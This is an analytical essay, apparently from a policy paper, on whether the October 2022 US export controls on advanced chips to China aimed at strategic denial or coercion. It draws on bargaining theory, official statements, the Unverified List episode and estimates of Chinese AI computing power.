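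In *US economic statecraft and great power competition*, Lee and Maher (2022) separate technology from the rest of the economy and describe four types of American strategy: economic containment, technological containment, national economic competition and national technological competition. In their account, Washington chooses based on what kind of economic or technological capability officials think a rival has and what kind of security challenge they think it poses. Japan was a formidable competitor in the 1980s, but Washington negotiated limits on Japanese exports, currency agreements and semiconductor deals instead of containing Japan through anything like CoCom.

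Lee and Maher observed that the United States had adopted containment measures against particular Chinese companies without systematically separating the two economies. Their article came out on 3 October 2022, days before BIS extended its chip controls to the whole country. Those controls still fit technological containment better than economic warfare, because they did not restrict most trade between the two countries. They are broader than a strategic embargo in the narrow sense, because the chips also have many civilian uses.

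In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) rate an asset as more strategic the more important it is, the more it benefits or harms people other than its buyers and sellers, and the more those effects favour one country over its rivals. Military usefulness alone does not make a good worth withholding. They point out that machine guns matter in war but that states can readily buy or make them. An asset can qualify as strategic through dependency, which is much the same idea as a chokepoint, or through high barriers to entry. Ding and Dafoe put integrated circuits in the first category from 1980 onwards. For the second, they cite aircraft engines, in which Chinese defence firms still lagged behind the leading producers despite government support. Advanced chips have both features, so a cut-off can harm a country that depends on them, and the barriers to entry prolong that harm.

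### Denial as a delay

In practice, strategic denial delays a rival for an uncertain length of time, though governments may describe it as permanent. A rival with enough money and engineers will eventually find or build a substitute. In the First World War, the British naval blockade stopped Germany from importing nitrates for explosives from Chile, the world's main supplier. German chemical plants replaced much of the lost supply with compounds made from nitrogen in the air, and Germany fought on for four years.

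To see how the timing matters, suppose a rival that can buy chips freely has 60 per cent of the leader's computing power every year. Under a control it has only 30 per cent for four years, then recovers to 50, 70 and 90 per cent as its home production matures. The middle column shows the case in which the rival would have built up the same home production even without a control.

| Year | No control, home production stays small | No control, home production grows anyway | Control |
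|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 6 | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 7 | 60% | 90% | 90% |

If the control caused the rival to develop its own industry, the right comparison is between the first and last columns of percentages. Denial then helps the leader if the contest is decided in the first five years, and it helps most in the first four. If year seven decides the contest, the control has backfired, because the rival has 90 per cent of the leader's computing power instead of 60. If the deciding year is as likely to be year seven as one of the first four, the expected gain and loss cancel out.

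The control's effect on the rival's total computing over the seven years depends on how fast the leader's computing power grows. If the leader's computing power stays constant, the rival does 21 per cent less computing than it would have done with free access to chips. If the leader's computing power doubles every year, the rival does 21 per cent more, because the later percentages apply to much larger quantities.

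The result changes if China, or any other rival, would have developed its own industry anyway. The control then leaves it 30 points worse off in each of the first four years and 10 in the fifth, and never helps it. So the case for denial depends heavily on how fast the rival's industry would have grown without the control, which nobody can observe directly. A government that already wanted self-sufficiency may have needed little encouragement. But its companies may have preferred proven foreign chips as long as they could buy them, and a control takes away that choice and gives domestic chipmakers a guaranteed market.

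Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, found that modern economies were resilient under attack in the two world wars, and that economic warfare was powerful eventually but acted slowly. He concludes that it belongs to wars of attrition and complements military measures but cannot replace them. This casts doubt on whether denial could settle a contest within a few years. However, Harrison studied blockades and bombing directed against whole economies, and the loss of a single input that is hard to replace might take effect sooner.

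### The commitment problem

Under strategic denial, the exporter loses sales and the buyer loses chips, so in principle both should prefer a deal in which trade continues and the buyer agrees not to use the chips for military purposes. A state may choose denial because it sees no way to make such an agreement hold.

The theory comes from research on why states go to war. War is destructive, so both sides would normally prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which states cannot trust each other to keep an agreement because no higher authority can enforce it. He compares them to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can rely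 on the other's promise.

In Fearon's models, each state knows the other's motives perfectly and those motives never change. Even so, one state may later be in a position to gain from breaking the agreement. A growing power can sincerely offer restraint, but it cannot bind itself not to use the power it gains later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed when this is serious enough to prevent a settlement. In his model, two sides divide a set of benefits in each period. Either can fight to secure a share permanently, but fighting destroys part of the total. The weaker side can avoid a fight by promising the stronger one a good share in the future. If the weaker side is growing quickly, though, it will want to break that promise once it is strong. The other side foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage. In general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts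 by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting.

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and the growing state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning today. The other state would have a 60 per cent chance, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the benefits to it. If it waits and the growing state's chance rises to 70 per cent, the growing state can demand 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, leaving only 0.44, so the other state does better by fighting now. If the growing state's chance rises only to 60 per cent, waiting leaves 0.52, so the other state does better by keeping the peace. When states care about the future almost as much as the present, the other state does better by fighting now if the growing state's chance would rise by more than *f*/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction that war destroys. In this example, that threshold is 25 percentage points.

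If a rival's growth depends on goods that a state supplies, a state that fears such a shift can stop supplying them instead of accepting the shift or going to war. Trade is then one cause of the shift, so the problem is closer to another that Powell discusses, bargaining over things that are themselves sources of strength. His examples include the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that gives whoever holds it a military advantage. A state that gives up something of this kind is weaker in the next round of bargaining, so the other side can ask for more.

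According to Powell, Fearon showed in a 1996 paper that a state in that position will keep making concessions, and the two sides will never fight, as long as small concessions produce only small changes in power. The side that is gaining demands just enough each time to leave the other indifferent between giving way and resisting. The state that is giving way can therefore lose a great deal without reaching a point where it would do better to resist.

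Bargaining can still break down if one concession produces a sudden jump in power. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size could be enough if the states are patient. Powell traced this result to an assumption that makes the losses from war negligible over a long period. When he assumed instead that war destroys a fixed share *f* of the benefits, only a jump larger than *f*/(1 − *f*) was sure to cause a breakdown, and he thought jumps of that size less plausible. For chips, this suggests that a government might reasonably sell modest quantities but refuse a sale that would push its rival past a military threshold. Total denial makes more sense if such a threshold exists and nobody knows where it is.

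Suppose the rival offers a concession worth 30 now, in money or policy, in return for chips. If the rival later breaks its promise of restraint, the exporter loses 50. If the probability that the promise holds is *r*, the expected loss is (1 − *r*) × 50. The sale is worthwhile only if this loss is less than 30, so *r* must be above 0.4.

If the potential loss rises to 100, the probability that the promise holds must be above 0.7, and for a loss of 300 it must be above 0.9. A government that expects a catastrophic loss will therefore reject almost any deal, even with a rival it considers fairly trustworthy. The loss should include only the harm that the sale itself adds. If the rival would soon have made equivalent chips at home, the added harm might be 20, and the exporter could sell for 30 without any promise.

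The commitment problem is weaker for goods that need regular replacement. Accelerators become outdated within a few years, so a buyer that wants the next generation has a reason to keep its word, and the exporter can stop selling if the buyer breaks it. But the buyer keeps the models it has trained and the weapons it has designed even if the exporter stops selling it chips.

### The argument from a decisive window

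The case for denial is strongest if a temporary lead can become a lasting one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made this argument in detail for AI. He set it out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the American frontier, and developed it in two 2026 essays, *The Adolescence of Technology* and *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls he recommends.

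The argument for strategic denial has three premises: that computing power largely determines how capable a country's AI is, that a lead in AI during a short period could settle the balance of power, and that export controls can preserve the lead for that long.

Amodei bases the claim about computing power on scaling laws, the regular improvement in AI models as developers train them with more computation. To illustrate, he suggests that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Developers also keep finding cheaper methods, but they spend the savings on more capable models, so demand for chips continues to rise. In 2025 he expected an AI system smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

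One objection to strategic denial is that better methods can make up for missing chips. Amodei himself guessed in 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with equally good methods but a quarter of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model a year later. With a tenth, it would need about 20 months. Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 close to American models seven to ten months older.

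Better methods do not necessarily close the gap, since the leader can use them too. The dispute is therefore about whether relative or absolute capability matters. A shortage of chips only delays a rival from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a particular weapon, but it preserves the leader's relative advantage for as long as the shortage lasts. Chips also limit how many copies of a model a country can run. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million members, including 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on drone manufacture. A rival with an equally good model and half the chips could run only about half as many copies.

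The claim that a short period could be decisive depends on AI helping to build better AI. Amodei fears a "runaway advantage", in which the leading country uses each generation of AI to design the next and pulls further ahead. He writes that even a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. In his 2025 essay, he wrote that if China obtained millions of chips, both it and the United States would have highly capable AI, and China might take the lead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China did not obtain them, the United States and its allies would be the only ones with such systems, at least temporarily, and might make their lead last.

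This is the sort of sudden jump in power that makes bargaining fail in Powell's models. It is also the least certain part of the argument. Amodei wrote that it was unclear whether a world with only one leading power would last, and he called a durable advantage possible. His forecast has also slipped by about a year. In January 2025 he thought that AI smarter than almost all humans was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and during 2026 he wrote that it could come if the scaling laws held for another year or two. That is a small slip for a forecast of this kind, but it matters when a control provides only a few years of advantage.

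*Hard Then, Harder Now* instead predicts a long technological rivalry in which a country can become a serious military threat without reaching the frontier. The Soviet Union trailed the United States in technology from the 1970s onwards and remained dangerous. China could obtain "good enough" capabilities by stockpiling, exploiting loopholes, stealing and adapting. This argument is strong for conventional weapons, where large numbers and adequate quality can make up for a technical gap. It is weaker if AI really does improve itself, which has no close parallel in the Cold War.

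The belief in a decisive window may worsen the rivalry. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls but doubted that an aggressively adversarial framing would lead to good outcomes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's commitment problem to the period before advanced AI arrives and finds a significant risk of war.

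Amodei argues that controls are likely to preserve the lead through the critical period. In January 2026 he estimated that China was several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expected the critical period to fall within those years. He did not think smuggling could fill the gap. A year earlier he had written that $1 billion of trade might stay hidden, but that $10 billion or $100 billion would be much harder to conceal, and that a million chips are difficult to move in secret.

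Controls may weaken sooner than this. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that they tend to expand, that expansion makes them harder to enforce, and that allied governments and companies then become less willing to co-operate. It quotes the historian Chris Miller as saying that even the most effective export controls can only "throw sand in the gears". But many of these problems take years to develop, and an advocate of a short window can accept that controls will eventually fail. Amodei wrote that he did not think a delay of more than a few years was possible, because China would build its own chips in the longer run.

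Another objection is that selling chips would keep China dependent on American suppliers and slow the growth of its own industry. Amodei replies that China is determined to develop that industry anyway, so sales would only give it "a big boost" in the meantime. This is the middle column of the delay example, where home production grows with or without a control. If he is right, denial is worthwhile even without a decisive window, and he says he would oppose sales even if powerful AI were much further off. If the controls have instead sped up Chinese chipmaking, the argument holds only if the window closes before the extra home production makes up for the denied imports.

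Amodei says the goal is to prevent military dominance, and that China should still enjoy the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Chip controls alone cannot separate military from civilian uses, because a hospital and an army can use the same data centre. *Economic containment as a strategy of Great Power competition* defines containment similarly, as weakening a state's material capacity to start military aggression. By that standard, the number of chips kept out of China is a poor measure of success, since some would never have had a military use.

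The later of Amodei's 2026 essays adds a conditional offer. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, withhold them from adversaries, and gradually admit other countries that meet its standards. Ideally, he writes, the whole world would eventually join. The scheme is partly coercive because denial would end for a country that complied. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China's government, which Amodei describes as an autocracy that already runs a high-tech surveillance state, would have to change the way it governs to gain access to the chips.

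## Which aim the October 2022 controls followed

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued two rules that mainly affected China. The larger one restricted advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment, and the evidence strongly suggests that its aim was strategic denial. The smaller one dealt with inspections of companies that receive American goods. It included a demand, a deadline and a way to avoid punishment, which makes it a nearly textbook case of coercion.

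### Five tests

Coercion and strategic denial should lead a government to write and do different things, even though officials may disagree about a policy's purpose or misstate their reasons in public.

| Question | Expected under coercion | Expected under strategic denial |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government make a demand? | Yes, one that the target could meet | No, or one so broad that nobody could expect compliance |
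| Was there a condition for release? | Yes, the target's compliance | No, or a condition unrelated to the target's conduct |
| Where did the harm fall? | On anything the target values | On a particular capability, with little effort to cause harm elsewhere |
| How would officials decide on licences, and for how long? | On terms that could ease if the target complied | By refusing most applications, with no end date |
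| What did officials offer afterwards? | Relief in return for concessions | No relief, and further rules to close gaps |

The demand, the condition for lifting the controls and any later offers are better evidence of the aim than the type of harm or the licensing policy. A target cannot comply with a demand it has never heard, and it has little reason to comply if nobody offers relief. The type of harm and the licensing policy cannot settle the question alone, because coercion by denial, like strategic denial, aims at a military capability, and a coercer may refuse every licence until the target gives way.

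### What the chip rule covered

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS required exporters to get a licence to send China any chip that met two thresholds at once. First, the number of trillions of operations the chip performed per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to reach 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers just meets this threshold. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. This matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators at once, which must keep passing results to one another.

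BIS also restricted weaker chips if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). The restriction made it harder to build such a machine from many chips below the main limit.

A further control covered factories. Exporters needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they knew that a fab in China would use it to develop or make chips and that the fab produced any of these:

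- logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with transistors that are not flat;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

Exporters who did not know what a fab in China produced still needed a licence to ship many items to it. BIS also restricted parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking machines.

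The rule also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before shipping, helping to ship or servicing items for an advanced Chinese fab, even if US rules did not otherwise apply to those items. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* reports that many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry then resigned, changed roles or lost their jobs. Finally, BIS used the foreign direct product rule to restrict the supply of more foreign-made goods to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centres, universities and surveillance companies.

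### Demand, release and licensing

BIS named no step that China could take to end the controls. It said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens. BIS could have used these complaints to coerce China, for example by offering licences to companies that stopped selling surveillance systems, but it made no such offer. It also said that the ability to produce advanced chips "indigenously within China" would be contrary to American interests. China could not have met this objection by promising to use the chips only in hospitals, because BIS objected to its capacity to make them.

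China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian and defence industries, helps explain why BIS applied the controls to the whole country. According to BIS, the policy made it harder for exporters to tell which items would end up in weapons programmes. This is an example of the commitment problem, because the seller cannot reliably check how the buyer uses the chips.

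The rule's one condition for release was that an international export control regime adopt controls on the same technology, in which case BIS would replace its own controls with the shared ones. The American control could therefore end because more countries had joined it, regardless of China's conduct.

The way the rule limited harm also fits denial. It left Chinese fabs free to make older chips, and BIS took some steps to limit the damage to other trade. A temporary licence let many foreign companies keep assembling and testing restricted chips in China for customers elsewhere until 7 April 2023. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix received one-year licences for their operations there.

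BIS also treated fabs in China differently depending on who owned them. Chinese-owned fabs faced a presumption of denial, while BIS promised case-by-case review for fabs whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or in a list of friendly countries. This suggests that BIS cared more about who controlled the technology than about causing general economic pain, since closing a Korean-owned fab would also eliminate Chinese jobs. The evidence is not conclusive, because the distinction also spared allies whose help Washington wanted.

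BIS set no expiry date and applied the presumption of denial to most applications for chips as well. It expected the new rules to produce about 1,700 extra applications a year, including 1,600 for advanced chips and related computers but only 25 for items used at advanced fabs. Three weeks later, Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, remarked that companies do not waste time on applications they know BIS will refuse, which may explain such low numbers.

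### Sullivan and the end of the "sliding scale"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described the new approach in a 16 September speech at a technology summit, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022). He said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

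A sliding scale raises the export limit as the best technology improves. Estevez said in October that he expected the new chip limits to be a fixed "floor" instead. If the performance of the best chips doubles with each two-year generation, a sliding scale set two generations behind would always let a rival buy chips with a quarter of the best performance. A fixed limit set at today's best performance would allow more at first, but only a quarter of the best performance after four years, an eighth after six and a thirty-second after ten. A fixed limit therefore widens the gap between what the leader uses and what it sells, unless officials later raise the limit.

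The aim of a maximum American lead in chips is hard to reconcile with coercion. A lead depends on both countries' capabilities, so a change in Chinese policy would satisfy the aim only if China gave up some capability. China could withdraw its ships from disputed waters or release political prisoners without altering the American lead.

But later in the same speech, Sullivan said that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries, and even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". The first purpose sounds like coercion, and the second is denial. As evidence, he cited the severe technology controls that the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He said that Russia had resorted to using chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

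The Russian controls had served different purposes at different times. According to Estevez, Washington warned Moscow what kind of measures would follow an invasion. This attempt at deterrence failed. Once the controls were in force, Washington could have used them for compellence by offering relief in exchange for withdrawal. The controls could also weaken the Russian army whether or not it withdrew. Sullivan's dishwasher example supports only this last use, because it concerns the quality of Russian weapons and not a change in Russian policy.

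Imposing costs is coercion only if the target can avoid or end them by complying. China had committed no single act like the invasion of Ukraine that it could reverse to earn relief, and Sullivan named no such act. His remark shows that a senior official thought export controls could serve both aims shortly before the October rules, but not that he meant to bargain with those rules.

### Estevez on changing China's behaviour

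The most revealing official statements come from *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of a 27 October event at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. In a remark that sounds coercive, Estevez began by saying that the October rule was part of a wider review of controls on China, and that the review would be done "when the Chinese change their behavior".

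Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon asked Estevez what China would have to do for the United States to halt the controls and then roll them back. Estevez replied that there was "a whole litany of things". Among other things, China would have to stop threatening its neighbours, using Western technology to violate human rights, stealing intellectual property and coercing companies. He then said, "My job is not to change their behavior." He explained that he was not a diplomat and that his task was to protect technology.

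The second answer is better evidence than the opening remark because he gave it in reply to a direct question about release. His list would have been useless as a demand because it covered much of China's foreign and domestic policy, set no measurable standard and attached no relief to any single step. A Chinese official who wanted the chip controls lifted could not have told from it what to do first. In terms of the earlier inequality, China would have had to give up an enormous amount to comply, with almost no chance of relief.

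Estevez judged the rule by how much it delayed China. He said that BIS had restricted components partly to slow China's development of its own chipmaking tools, and he thought the United States had slowed China down enough for now. He described a more modest goal than Sullivan had, saying that the United States was no longer trying to keep two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead". Both men were still describing a lead, which a government can preserve without obtaining any concessions.

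In one answer, Estevez did mix the two aims. A viewer asked how export controls fitted into "integrated deterrence", the Pentagon's term for using every instrument of national power to deter an opponent. Estevez called controls a mechanism to help shape behaviour. He said that if something began to happen "in the Straits", evidently a reference to Taiwan, he would expect the United States to take additional actions. The threat of further controls could thus deter China even though the existing ones were not up for negotiation.

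### What the United States offered afterwards

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Estevez's superior, gave a speech on China on 30 November 2022. According to the note in the *American Journal of International Law* that described the rule, she called semiconductors "ground-zero" in the technological competition with China and central to a new American investment strategy. This description grouped the controls with the $52.7 billion that Congress had approved that summer for domestic chip manufacturing and research. Both policies could increase the American lead even if China did not change its conduct.

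Raimondo had a better opportunity to bargain when she visited Beijing in August 2023. Chinese officials asked for looser export controls, and she told reporters that she had refused because the United States did not negotiate on national security. BIS tightened the chip rule two months later. That December, she warned American chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit so that China could use it for AI, she would control it the next day.

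Estevez told the CNAS audience that countries that adopted similar controls would be exempt from the foreign direct product rule. Allies could therefore escape American jurisdiction by restricting China themselves, but the United States made China no equivalent offer. The Trump administration later allowed sales of some restricted chips, but its decisions are weak evidence of what the previous administration intended in 2022.

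### Competing readings of the rule

Many outside analysts agreed that the aim was denial but thought it went far beyond the Chinese military. Gregory Allen of CSIS argued in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published four days after the rule, that the administration was trying to strangle large parts of China's technology industry. He pointed out that the controls reinforced one another, since China could not buy the best AI chips and American rules also restricted the software to design its own, the machines to make them and the parts to build those machines.

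Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a related argument in *Foreign Policy*, under the headline "Biden Is Now All-In on Taking Out China". At the CNAS event, he told Estevez that the rule might do more damage to China's economy than to its military, and asked whether officials had weighed this. Estevez answered that economic damage could be a consideration but that national security would outweigh it. He also denied that the United States wanted the "economic destruction of China". By his account, the administration accepted harm to civilian industry without seeking it.

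The administration presented the rule as a narrow military safeguard. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), a speech at the Brookings Institution, described the approach as a "small yard and high fence", with strict protection for a few technologies. Sullivan called the chip restrictions tailored measures and rejected Beijing's description of them as a technology blockade. Estevez had made a similar case in October 2022, saying that the rule covered only a subset of semiconductors and left China able to make chips for washing machines and car airbags.

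Calling the controls narrow is fair for the range of products but not for the range of users, because they restricted every user in China. Chinese airbag makers could carry on as before, but a Chinese hospital or online shop that wanted the fastest accelerators faced the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory. The administration included civilian buyers because it did not trust them to keep the chips from the military. Allen's image of strangling fits China's advanced computing better than its chip industry as a whole, which could still make older chips in large quantities.

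China's government saw the rule as containment. Its commerce ministry condemned it as "sci-tech hegemony". When Xi Jinping met President Biden in Bali on 14 November, he objected to "building walls and barriers" and severing supply chains, but did not publicly mention any concession that Washington wanted in return for access. Chinese officials also describe American technology restrictions as coercion, meaning a powerful country's abuse of economic pressure rather than a conditional threat in Schelling's sense.

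The American, Chinese and critical accounts differ on how much the United States meant to withhold and whether doing so was justified, but none describes the rule as an offer to supply chips in return for a change in Chinese policy.

### Weaker chips and private demands

The chip limits are the evidence that fits the denial reading least well. The main control applied only to chips that reached both limits, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing a chip's connections without slowing its processor. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 accelerator that ran at the same speed but exchanged 400 gigabytes per second with other chips instead of 600. It later sold the H800, a similar adaptation of the more powerful H100. BIS did not close this gap until October 2023.

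A government determined to keep the largest possible lead would have been unlikely to allow, for a year, sales to China of chips with slower connections. Officials may have mainly wanted to stop China from building very large systems and overestimated how much the slower connections would hamper those systems. They may also have compromised with American companies that depended on Chinese sales. Coercion is another possible explanation, since a coercing government may leave some trade alone so that it can threaten to cut it off later.

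If Washington had allowed the remaining sales to continue as leverage, it would have needed to tell Beijing what to do to keep them. No such message became public before BIS stopped the sales, and the officials who had publicly defended the rule never described the gap that allowed them as a reward for good behaviour. The gap is better evidence that the administration pursued denial imperfectly than that it had another aim.

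Washington may have made a demand in private, and diplomatic records from 2022 could yet show it. The talks that led Libya to give up its nuclear programme stayed secret for nine months in 2003, and a researcher relying only on that summer's public statements would have missed the bargain.

The United States may have made a secret demand of China, but three facts make it unlikely that bargaining was the main purpose of the controls. Estevez, who ran the agency that could issue or refuse the licences, denied that his job was to change China's behaviour. Raimondo publicly refused to discuss relief when Chinese officials asked for it. The United States was also urging the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls, which would have made relief harder to trade because Washington could not lift those controls on its own authority.

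### The Unverified List

The other rule of 7 October concerned a much smaller problem. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies and organisations that it has been unable to confirm as legitimate buyers. US officials confirm buyers through end-use checks, in which they visit the buyer to see whether American goods are still there and in proper use, and may examine its records and customers. In China they need the government's co-operation, and Estevez told the CNAS audience that the Chinese had not been co-operative.

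The Unverified List hinders sales to a buyer more than it blocks them. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions for a listed buyer, and they must get a signed statement from the buyer before sending goods that need no licence. The Entity List is far more restrictive, because exporters can need a licence for every item under US jurisdiction, and BIS may review applications with a presumption of denial.

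In *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), BIS connected the two lists. It added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List because it had been unable to complete satisfactory checks on them. It also stated that a host government's sustained lack of co-operation could be grounds for putting a company on the Entity List. A policy memorandum of the same day set out a timetable with two steps:

1. If a government prevents a check for 60 days after the American request, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. This is the account in *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*, a law firm's note.
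2. If the government's lack of co-operation prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that for parties already on the Unverified List, this period began on 7 October. It therefore ended on 6 December.

Matthew Axelrod, BIS's head of export enforcement, openly threatened that where a government blocked timely checks, BIS would use the Unverified List "and if the delay is extreme enough, the Entity List" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List*, 2022). Estevez said that "the country and the companies are on notice".

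Unlike the chip rule, this policy meets every expectation for coercion. The demand was specific, and each side could see whether an inspection had taken place. A company that passed its inspection could leave the list. The threatened harm would fall on any company the Chinese government had shielded from inspection, regardless of what it made, so the threat's purpose was to pressure that government. The timetable gave the government a chance to act before the harm became severe.

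The rule also gave China some reason to believe the promise. On the day BIS listed 31 Chinese parties, it removed nine others because it had been able to verify them, which showed that a check could lead to relief.

China's commerce ministry criticised the American measures on 10 October, but the checks went ahead. On 16 December, ten days after the deadline, BIS announced that it had verified 26 Chinese parties and one in Pakistan and was removing them from the Unverified List. In the same notice (Justia, *Bureau of Industry and Security December 16, 2022*, 2022), it moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because their government had prevented timely checks. BIS removed another 27 Chinese parties from the Unverified List in August 2023, shortly before Raimondo's trip to Beijing, and the Chinese government welcomed the decision.

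### How much the comparison can show

The two rules come close to a natural experiment because the same agency issued them on the same day against the same government. With one, Washington made a limited demand and offered a way out, and it got at least part of what it wanted within ten weeks. With the other, it made no usable demand and got no concession in exchange for relief.

The smaller threat could achieve more, as in this hypothetical case. Suppose that allowing an inspection would do China 5 units of harm and an Entity List designation would do it 20. If China puts the chance of designation after refusal at 0.9 and the chance of relief after compliance at 0.8, the inequality gives a ceiling of (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) × 20 = 14 on the harm it would accept from a concession. The inspection falls below that ceiling, so compliance is worthwhile. If the chip rule caused fifty times as much harm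 as the designation but China expected it to remain whatever happened, the ceiling would be zero.

The episode also bears on the assurance dilemma. The United States imposed its harshest chip controls yet on China on the same day it asked China to trust a promise about inspections. The controls could have destroyed that promise's credibility but apparently did not, perhaps because BIS had tied its inspection demand to a separate punishment, as Pauly recommends.

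BIS did not promise to spare inspected companies from all other restrictions. On the day it removed the 26 Chinese parties from the Unverified List, it also announced that it was adding 36 organisations to the Entity List. One of the 36, the large Chinese flash memory maker YMTC, came off the Unverified List only because BIS was moving it to the more serious Entity List for other reasons. The further removals in 2023 suggest that the limited assurance of relief from the Unverified List was enough to keep the inspections going.

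It is less certain how much of China's co-operation the threat produced. The nine removals on 7 October show that some checks had succeeded before the new timetable existed. Xi and Biden met in November, and a general effort to improve relations may have helped. Chinese companies also wanted inspections because being on the Unverified List made foreign suppliers wary. The removals are an imperfect measure of co-operation, because they do not show how many requests China refused or delayed.

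Russia faced the same policy and did not comply. Its companies had less to lose from a new listing, because the United States had already cut off much of their trade after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia also had less reason to expect inspections to restore normal trade. This fits the view that both the additional harm and the promise of relief matter, but Russia was at war and differed from China in too many ways for a reliable comparison.

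The two October rules differed most in what China would have had to give up. Allowing an American official to visit a warehouse is a small concession, and China could stop the visits at any time. A concession big enough to justify the return of advanced chips might have affected its armed forces or internal security. The smaller rule's success shows that China would make a minor, reversible concession under American pressure, but not whether it would have made a major one to escape the chip controls. The Biden administration never tested a specific exchange of that kind.

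## How far denial has held back Chinese AI and military capability

Strategic denial succeeds if China has less capability than it would have had without the controls. China can therefore make rapid progress even when the controls are working, or fall behind for unrelated reasons. By December 2026 China had far less computing power for AI than the United States, and the controls probably explain a good part of the difference. Its best models trailed American ones by months. There was little public evidence that the controls had affected its armed forces.

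### What China would have done anyway

Nobody can observe how China would have developed if it had kept its access to foreign chips. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied 90 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and models. Chinese companies would probably have kept buying from Nvidia, but their government already wanted a domestic chip industry. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, had made technological self-reliance a national priority.

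The controls seem to have strengthened that drive. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that restrictions spurred Chinese firms to replace foreign technology. They also report that around major US policy events, developers more often "forked" online code for language models, making a copy to work on. Forks of Chinese projects rose by 0.143 per project per week and forks of American ones by 0.012. After October 2022, Chinese researchers turned more towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

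The comparison between countries accounts for trends that affected both, such as the worldwide rush into language models after ChatGPT, but not for a Chinese push that would have happened anyway. The effect is also small, about one extra copy per project every seven weeks.

Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, attributed Chinese developers' shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as to the controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If the two countries' industries differed by the same ratio, American companies would buy four or five times as much hardware as Chinese companies even if China could buy freely. One pair of companies is a poor basis for this estimate, and the controls may discourage Chinese investment by leaving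 less hardware to buy. Still, China would probably have trailed in computing power without any controls.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy whose other half is to expand computing power in the United States and partner countries. Either half can widen the gap with China, so a growing gap does not prove that the controls work.

### Computing power

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. That is a ratio of roughly seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine to one. The Institute for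 Progress (IFP), a Washington research institute, estimated a sixteenfold American advantage in a narrower category, computing power for training models.

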